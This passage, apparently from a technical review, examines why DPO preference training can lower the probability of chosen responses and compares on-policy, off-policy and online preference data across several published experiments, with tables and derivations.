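The proof rules out squeezing as a complete explanation, but its setting is narrow. After the first token where two long responses differ, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts. The upward and downward pushes then act on separate softmax distributions, so their side effects do not directly cancel. Squeezing can still occur along the rejected response, and shared parameters determine how far it spreads to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real models and describe the findings of Razin and colleagues as consistent with their own.

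### Similar responses as an alternative cause

Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and used single-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
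|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The fall for Llama in the third row was almost total but harmless. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers also made opposite answers more likely.

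Unlike in the simple model, the hidden embedding can change. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding and the token's *unembedding* vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in a similar direction.

Suppose training can change just one coordinate of the hidden embedding, on which the unembeddings of Yes, No and Never are 1, −1 and −2. If No is the chosen token and Never the rejected one, the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the coordinate rises. A step of size 1 has this effect:

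| Token | Unembedding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But both tokens have lost probability, and most of it has gone to "Yes". In a full model, changes to the unembeddings also push the chosen token up, and displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden embedding outweighs them.

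For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=V_w\cdot V_l-\|V_w\|^2$$

where $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and the rejected response. The score has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. High scores mean similar responses.

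To test this, the researchers ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by their score for each model and trained on separate subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the scores in a subset, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the subsets with low scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict displacement. Since other models wrote all of UltraFeedback's responses, off-policy pairs can produce either a rise or a fall.

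### A failure with self-generated pairs

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to train two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of each model's own responses. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, the model being trained wrote two responses. A judge model classified each as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, the ranking model PairRM chose between them.

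DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. As with No and Never, DPO moved probability from both responses to the opposite behaviour, in this case compliance.

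Razin and colleagues then tried three changes. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the failure. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The third change replaced the self-generated pairs with responses written by various other models and labelled by people. These off-policy pairs caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

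This counts against blaming off-policy data for displacement in general, because the models had written the pairs themselves, although only once, before training. The comparison shows that on-policy sampling can create the condition that Razin and colleagues identify as harmful, since a model that usually refuses will often produce two similar refusals. It does not show that off-policy responses are safer, because the replacement pairs also had different labels and clearer contrasts.

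### Whether rejected responses dominate the update

Yan and colleagues offer a third account, based on the size of the gradients. They argue that DPO makes rejected responses drop drastically, then loses its ability to improve the chosen ones, and finally disperses probability over responses outside the data. Their argument differentiates the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

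If the chosen response has a probability of 0.7 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected probability is 700 times as large as the gradient with respect to the chosen probability. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (for beta below 1), while the gradient for the chosen probability vanishes. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the same ratio and calls it the root cause of DPO's weaknesses.

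Training changes parameters, however, and a given change in a logit moves a small probability by only a small amount, so the factor $1/\pi$ in the gradient cancels. The two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are exactly equal in size because they share the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Both papers contain this result. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the per-token gradients are on the same scale, and the first theorem in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* gives equal and opposite changes to the two logits.

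A smaller asymmetry remains between likely and unlikely tokens. In the four-option example, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has a length of 0.37 for A and 1.24 for D. If A were a chosen token in one context and D a rejected token in a similar but separate context, the downward push would be about 3.3 times as strong as the upward one. If the gradients with respect to the parameters had the same ratio of lengths, a cosine of 0.30 between them would be enough to lower the chosen token's probability. An unlikely rejected response can therefore cause displacement even when it is less similar to the chosen one, so the effects described by the two leading explanations can reinforce each other.

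*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* also simulates updates over 100 possible responses. When the pairs come evenly from all responses, DPO's largest updates can fall far from both the responses the policy favours and those judges prefer. When the pairs come from the policy, DPO's updates resemble those of methods like PPO. The paper proposes Balanced-DPO, which weights each response's log-ratio by the other response's share of their summed log-probabilities. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −150, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. On a safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored better on both helpfulness and harmlessness with Balanced-DPO than with DPO. But another variant, which rebalanced the gradients in both directions and did best on synthetic data, was very unstable on real models, with sudden jumps in the validation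 loss.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs in the same test

Yan and colleagues compared all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. They began with a toy network that had four chosen, four rejected and two unseen responses. On-policy responses each started with a probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones with 0.02. The fully on-policy case was the mildest: the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. But the toy model favours that result, because if all eight trained responses start at 0.02, the two unseen ones already hold 84% of the probability before training begins.

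They then trained two sizes of Baichuan2 on school mathematics. For the on-policy responses, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on two test sets, MATH* (2,000 problems) and SuperCLUE-Math (1,072).

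| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH* | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH* | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| On-policy / on-policy | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Off-policy / on-policy | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| On-policy / off-policy | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

On-policy pairs were best or tied for best in every column. Their advantage was small for the 33B model, for which fully off-policy pairs did equally well on SuperCLUE-Math. It was large for the 13B model, but that model's "on-policy" responses came from the larger model, so they were not strictly on-policy. Yan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two models share training data, though the 13B model may also have gained from a stronger teacher.

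The changes in average log-probability per token fit the proposed mechanism only in part:

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| On-policy / off-policy | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

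The log-probability of rejected responses fell least with on-policy pairs, as Yan and colleagues predicted. The log-probability of chosen responses fell only with on-policy pairs, but the drop was small and evidently benign, since those pairs gave the best results. A fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore a poor sign of failure unless it is large or the probability shifts to harmful responses.

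Yan and colleagues also describe DPO as unstable because its accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated during training, while the accuracy of a reward model trained on the same data rose more smoothly. This is variation within a run. They did not repeat the four combinations with several seeds or a range of settings, so the experiment is evidence that on-policy data gives better results on average, but it does not show that the results vary less.

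### Many pairs at once

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) derives that a DPO step should raise a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the start of training, the predicted win rate is 50% for every response, so a response that wins 70% of the time should become more likely at first. If its predicted win rate later reaches 90%, it should become less likely.

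Kim, Bai and colleagues' theorem leaves out how updating one response affects others, but their experiments show that these effects matter. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar to it became more likely, while the rejected one became less likely. After one step on a batch of pairs, however, many chosen responses became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarities in meaning across the dataset, since making the rejected response in one pair less likely can do the same to the chosen response in another.

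They recommend including more high-quality responses and refreshing the data in rounds. A stronger outside model could supply such responses as well.

### How beta and the learning rate enter

DPO weights each pair's update by $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Beta determines how soon the update weakens. The table shows how much of its initial weight a pair retains.

| Gap between the two log-ratios | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
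|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.009% | 54% |
| 300 | Practically 0% | 9.5% |

At beta 0.01, DPO keeps pushing a rejected response down long after the policy has stopped generating it. A low beta also scales down the whole gradient, but in practice this does little to limit these updates because Adam, a common optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The learning rate then controls how far each step goes.

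The probabilities of both responses can fall a long way before the updates weaken much. Suppose the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response falls from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected response falls by 1,100. The typical probability of a token in the chosen response drops from 26% to 0.9%, but the gap between the two log-ratios is only 100. At beta 0.01, the pair keeps 54% of its initial weight, so training continues to push the responses apart. At beta 0.1, it keeps almost none. A lower learning rate also limits the drop, because the policy moves less in the same number of updates.

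Another option is to train only on pairs with a clear difference in quality, as Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did in *Less is More*. They combined the margins from an external reward model with the implicit reward margins of small models trained with DPO, and gave low priority to any pair that looked ambiguous on either measure. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 points compared with training on all of it. With the same batch size and number of epochs, a tenth of the data also means a tenth of the updates, so the policy has less opportunity to drift. With self-generated pairs, training on a selected quarter of the data gave a gain of about 3 points. Even when one reward model had picked the best and worst of several samples, a second reward model often gave them similar scores.

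## Experiments that change only where responses are sampled

If fresh samples help because they come from the current policy, then changing only the source of the responses should change the result. This is hard to test because new responses need new labels, which usually come from a different judge than the one that labelled the old pairs. Online training also exposes the model to many more distinct responses than a fixed dataset does. The main attempts date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Their finding that online training does better on average has mostly held up, for instance in the 8-billion-parameter experiments by Kim and colleagues. Later work has mainly changed the explanation for this finding.

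### Online feedback from a larger model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made online versions of three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss falls to zero once the gap between the two responses' log-ratios reaches $1/\beta$. At every step the policy, Google's PaLM 2-XS, wrote two responses to a prompt, a larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose the better one, and the policy trained on the result as an ordinary preference pair. The offline versions used existing pairs with human labels.

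On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. The researchers then picked the best version of each model for human raters to compare, so the drop did not determine the result of that comparison.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality from 1 to 5, online and offline |
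|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

The online models wrote longer answers, which raters tend to like, but on summaries online DPO also scored higher among answers of similar length.

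The online models had a different labeller as well as different responses, so these margins reflect both changes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed how much the labeller matters by repeating online DPO on summaries with smaller labellers and the same sampling procedure. With Gemini Pro as judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the labeller, 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS still beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time.

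### The same loss and the same source of judgement

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed a much closer comparison. They used four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each one they took these steps:

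1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. This "golden" model stood in for human judgement from then on.
2. The golden model relabelled every pair in the dataset.
3. In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter T5X policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. In the online arm, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same relabelled pairs. An identical policy then trained with the same IPO loss on its own fresh samples, and this smaller preference model chose the winners.

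The golden model scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed baseline over 2,048 prompts. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, so they could compare policies that had moved equally far.

In this design, the online arm has no information about preferences that the offline arm lacks, because its labeller was trained on the same pairs. The labeller also makes mistakes that the golden labels do not contain. One might therefore expect the two arms to tie, or the offline arm to win.

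In both arms, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. This pattern, known as over-optimization, arises when a policy keeps improving on an imperfect training signal at the expense of real quality. The online arm reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The difference between the peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

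The tuning favoured the offline arm:

| | Online arm | Offline arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
| Updates | 4,000 | 4,000 and 20,000 |

Tang and colleagues pooled the offline runs and could therefore use the best offline result at each KL divergence. For the online arm, they used a single setting that earlier work had tuned on summaries, and they did not retune it for the other tasks. The online advantage therefore cannot come from a more favorable choice of settings. That one setting worked on four tasks is also weak evidence of robustness, although testing only one setting does not show how much the results would have varied across a grid.

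The offline pairs were fairly close to the policy at the start. Before preference training, Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy on both responses from every pair, and they treat the dataset as roughly equivalent to samples from the starting model. Their comparison is therefore mainly between stale and fresh responses, and is less informative about text from an unfamiliar model.

### Replaying the online data

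One possible explanation was that the online run trained on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run had generated, with its label, and trained offline policies on this collection in random order. The prompts, responses, labels and loss were the same as in the online run. Only the order differed, so an offline policy could train early on responses that the online policy had written near the end.

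The shuffled data barely improved on the ordinary offline data, even though the researchers again pooled runs with several learning rates and betas. The exception was Chat Arena, where shuffled replay came close to the online result. On the other datasets, the content of the data could not by itself explain the gap with the online result. Kim and colleagues' coverage theory does not fully explain this gap either, because the shuffled data included all the later, better samples.

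A small amount of shuffling did no visible harm, so the responses did not have to be perfectly fresh.

Replaying the pairs in their original order should repeat the online run exactly. Getting this to work took considerable effort, because the learning curves diverged drastically if the replay lost one or two batches or split the same text into different tokens. Once the data matched token for token, the two runs' training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of training. They drifted apart slowly towards the end, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware, but the final policies were about equally good.

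This is unusually direct evidence that a tiny change in the data can put preference training on a different trajectory. It is weaker evidence that such changes easily reduce quality, because Tang and colleagues describe the divergence in the learning curves, not in final win rates, and the runs with mild shuffling kept their quality.

### Better responses and better classification

A second possible explanation was that the original responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and ended far below the policy that generated them. In theory, IPO should find a policy at least somewhat better than the one that generated its data, provided that policy gives every response a reasonable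 probability. This condition fails in practice because a finished policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses.

The result means that good responses can be of little use if they lie far from the policy being trained. Quality can still matter in offline data, since Pan and colleagues later got a clear gain when the chosen responses were better, without any on-policy data.

Tang and colleagues also tested the policies as classifiers. A policy trained with IPO can classify a pair by predicting that the response with the higher log-ratio $h(y)$ wins. The offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the original pairs. The online policies stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing, although they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. This fits the later finding by Mahadik and colleagues that held-out preference loss is a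 poor guide for choosing settings.

The reason is probably that the online policy's responses change as it learns to separate them, so it never trains on a fixed set. The offline policy trains repeatedly on the same pairs and often separates them by making both responses less likely, the rejected one more so. The log-probability of the winning responses in the original data fell in every arm, but most in the offline one.

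### A loss without a downward push, and larger models

To check whether the gap was specific to contrastive losses, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with Best-of-2, supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on Chat Arena, offline training did about as well or slightly better.

With Best-of-2, offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training. The order of the data therefore mattered for IPO, which lowers the probability of the losing response, but not for Best-of-2, which only raises the probability of the winning one. This would be expected if the harm comes from lowering the probability of responses that the policy rarely writes at that point in training.

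The gap between offline and online training narrowed with larger policies but did not close. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3 and 11 billion parameters, using the 90th percentile of each method's scores as its best achievable result. On two of three tasks, the shuffled replay gained considerably on online training as the policies grew. Ordinary offline training gained more slowly. The content of the data may therefore explain more of the gap in large models than in small ones, so the 770-million-parameter result may not apply directly to current systems.

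### Data close to the starting policy

What did help offline training was data from near the policy's starting point. Tang and colleagues built pairs from the starting model and from two stages of the online run, always with labels from the golden model:

| Source of the two responses | Near the starting policy | Contrast between the responses | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Low | Among the best |
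| Starting model and step 800 | One | High | Among the best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | High | Worse |
| Step 4,000 twice | Neither | Low | Worse |

Pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 did no better than two samples from step 4,000, so contrast alone did not help. Replacing the step-4,000 response in the mixed pairs with one from the starting model did help, although the replacement was of lower absolute quality. The ranking of the two best datasets varied by task. Tang and colleagues suggest that such data supports one solid improvement on the starting policy, much as the first stage of online training does.

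### When the best responses are unlikely

The benefit of on-policy sampling varies by setting. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when it matters, and varied the age of the responses within a single algorithm. In their PPO runs, each update used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. Every update used new responses when the policy generated 64, but with 256 they updated it four times before sampling again, so the last update used responses generated three updates earlier. The loss and the reward model stayed the same.

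They began with a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. Sampling responses from a more recent version of the policy led to faster learning and higher rewards. The difference was much smaller when the starting policy already tended to write the best responses.

The same pattern appeared in language models with artificial rewards for length:

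| Reward and data | Are the best responses likely at the start? | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter is better | No | Faster learning and higher reward |
| Shorter is better, with pairs skewed away from the starting policy | No | Larger gains |
| Close to the average length is better | Yes | Almost none |

In the average-length task, more on-policy data brought no clear gain, and the most on-policy data sometimes made training unstable.

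Fresher samples again gave higher scores when the reward was a more realistic one built from AlpacaFarm preference data. This held for Pythia-1.4B trained with either REINFORCE, a simple relative of PPO, or reward-weighted regression, which fine-tunes on samples weighted by their exponentiated reward.

Tajwar and colleagues separately tested the *negative gradient*, their term for the push that lowers the probability of bad responses. With only offline data, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in both tasks that rewarded short answers, and on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The two methods tied in the average-length task. When the best responses were unlikely at the start, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and finished higher than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy supervised methods. On-policy sampling and the negative gradient therefore complement each other, and an experiment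 that removes one can understate the value of the other.

Their explanation rests on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training on good responses minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is large if the policy neglects anything the best policy $\pi^*$ would write. On-policy reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is large if the policy writes things that the best policy would not. Suppose A and B are good responses and C is bad:

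| | A | B | C | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread-out policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The spread-out policy, which writes the bad response 40% of the time, scores better on the supervised measure. The concentrated policy almost always writes a good response but has lost most of its variety, and it scores better on the on-policy measure.

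The negative gradient also concentrates the policy, through the same squeezing that Ren and Sutherland regard as a cause of damage. Concentration can help or do harm, depending on whether the response the policy comes to favour is good. With on-policy sampling, that response soon appears in a pair, where a judge can reject it if it is bad, but training on fixed pairs lacks this check.

The mixed results that Sun and colleagues later got across three models also limit the general advice in the title of the 2024 paper.

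### Regularization that works only on fresh samples

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to the regularization term, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model but stops working properly when all the data is off-policy.

IPO shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss expands to

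$$\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2=\Delta^2-\frac{\Delta}{\tau}+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The middle term rewards a wider gap and the square holds it back. If both responses are independent samples from the current policy, the average gradient of the square is

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\Delta^2\big]=4\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=4\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

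The cross terms vanish because the average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero, so the squared term acts exactly like a KL penalty on the whole policy when the samples are fresh. On fixed pairs, it only limits the gap between two recorded responses. The 2025 paper adds that offline data shifts weight towards responses the reference model would rarely write, and that this distortion grows as the policy moves away.

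This account fits Tang and colleagues' main result, that online policies improved more for the same KL divergence. It also fits the contrast between IPO and Best-of-2 in the shuffled replay, since Best-of-2 has no reference-model term for stale data to distort. But Best-of-2 also doesn't lower the probability of rejected responses, so the explanation based on unlikely rejected responses could also account for the contrast.

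### The preference model as a rival explanation

Online and iterative methods usually train a separate preference model, whereas offline DPO does not. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this extra model accounts for a substantial part of the gap that others had attributed to on-policy sampling.

The experiments used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. A reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the true preferences. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and an explicit preference model picked the best and the worst. This preference model had the same architecture and starting point as the policy, except for a new output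 layer that gives each response a single score. It was trained on the same original pairs.

Even so, the explicit model judged responses better than a DPO policy did. When both had to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 candidates, the explicit model was more accurate every time. Zhang and colleagues think DPO's way of representing preferences is too flexible. In a test with random labels, a DPO policy memorized the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model stayed at chance.

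To use this advantage without new samples, they distilled the explicit model into offline training. DPO treats every recorded winner as certain to win. Their method, DP3O, replaces that certainty with a target probability $t$:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\big[t\log\sigma(m)+(1-t)\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $m$ is the implicit reward margin, $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the original label. The update is proportional to $t-\sigma(m)$. With $\hat p=0.7$ and $\alpha=0$, the update reaches zero at a margin of 0.85 and reverses above it, while plain DPO would keep widening the margin.

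| Method | Average win rate | Reward gain over the starting model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| Offline DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

The win rate averages comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses. Distillation closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO in win rate, and about a third in reward gain. Softer labels in general do not explain the improvement, since two methods that soften every label by the same amount scored below ordinary DPO, at 54.7% and 58.3%.

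Another experiment separates fresh sampling from the explicit model. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with labels from the policy's own implicit rewards, and they also ran DP3O iteratively:

| | Fixed pairs | Fresh samples in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicit model, soft labels | 68.0% | 74.3% |

Fresh sampling added 3.5 points without the explicit model and 6.3 points with it. The explicit model added 4.7 points on fixed pairs and 7.5 on fresh samples. Each therefore helped on its own and added more when combined with the other. The figures come from a single setting of learning rate and beta, with no reported spread across seeds, so the exact size of each contribution is uncertain.

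The shuffled replay experiment by Tang and colleagues also shows that the preference model does not fully explain the gap between online and offline training. The offline policy was trained on labels from the same explicit preference model as the online policy, but it still performed worse on most datasets.

The gain from distillation was smaller on real benchmarks. Compared with published DPO results, DP3O raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

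The labeller's quality can even reverse the ranking of iterative and offline DPO. When Zhang and colleagues flipped preferences with a probability of 30%, DP3O reached an average win rate of 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. At 45%, when the labels were close to random, offline DPO still reached 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after its first round to 11.3% after its third. In each round, a preference model that had learned almost nothing labelled new samples from the policy, so the new data compounded the errors.

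## When responses from other models work better

The ranking of data sources also depends on the model being trained. Sun and colleagues trained five models with one round of DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or pairs sampled from the model itself, using the same prompts and labeller for both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | After off-policy data | After on-policy data |
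|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Only Llama, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, gained more from its own samples. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the other models' responses as from its own. The differences for the three weakest models may be partly noise, because a win rate of 5% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, but Zephyr's seven-point gap is too large to be explained that way.

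A second round started from each of these trained models:

| Model | Off-policy twice | Off-policy, then on-policy | On-policy, then off-policy | On-policy twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

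Zephyr clearly did best when trained on off-policy data first and on-policy data second. Reversing the order lowered its score by 11 points. One likely reason is that the first round taught Zephyr to write better answers, which then made better training data for the second.

Every DPO run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a beta of 0.01. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one dataset can be the worst for another, so some of these rankings might change if each data source had its own settings.

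### Two stages and a test for the boundary

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, a model has learned little about what the judge prefers and gains most from diverse responses. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already writes fairly good answers and gains more from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama had reached the second stage before the experiment, Zephyr entered it after a round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

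The boundary test uses 2,000 prompts and doesn't require a DPO run. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the recommended choice is on-policy data. The test takes about 3% as much compute as a training epoch.

| Model | Policy's share of wins at the start | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
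|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | 66% | 58% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 47% | 38% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | 26% | 24% |

(The paper's formula puts the dataset's wins in the numerator, but its algorithm and results only make sense if the score is the policy's share.)

The recommended data gave the better result in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the test recommended on-policy data but off-policy data did better. Qwen and Pythia add six correct predictions, although the test recommended off-policy data in all six and the differences for Pythia are tiny. Their results also suggest that size does not determine the stage, since Pythia is about as large as Zephyr.

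The test is meant to identify which source is closer to an ideal distribution, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The derivation assumes that a policy always assigns higher probability to its own samples than to the dataset's, which is roughly true of these models. In practice, the test only measures which source writes better answers according to the judge, so a source could win every comparison with one excellent answer per prompt and still cover very little of the ideal distribution.

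Quality alone cannot explain Zephyr's first round, however. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones, with a length-controlled win rate of 58.8%, yet they did less for the untrained model:

| Source of the responses | Zephyr's first round | Second round, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
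| UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.5% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7% | 33.3% |

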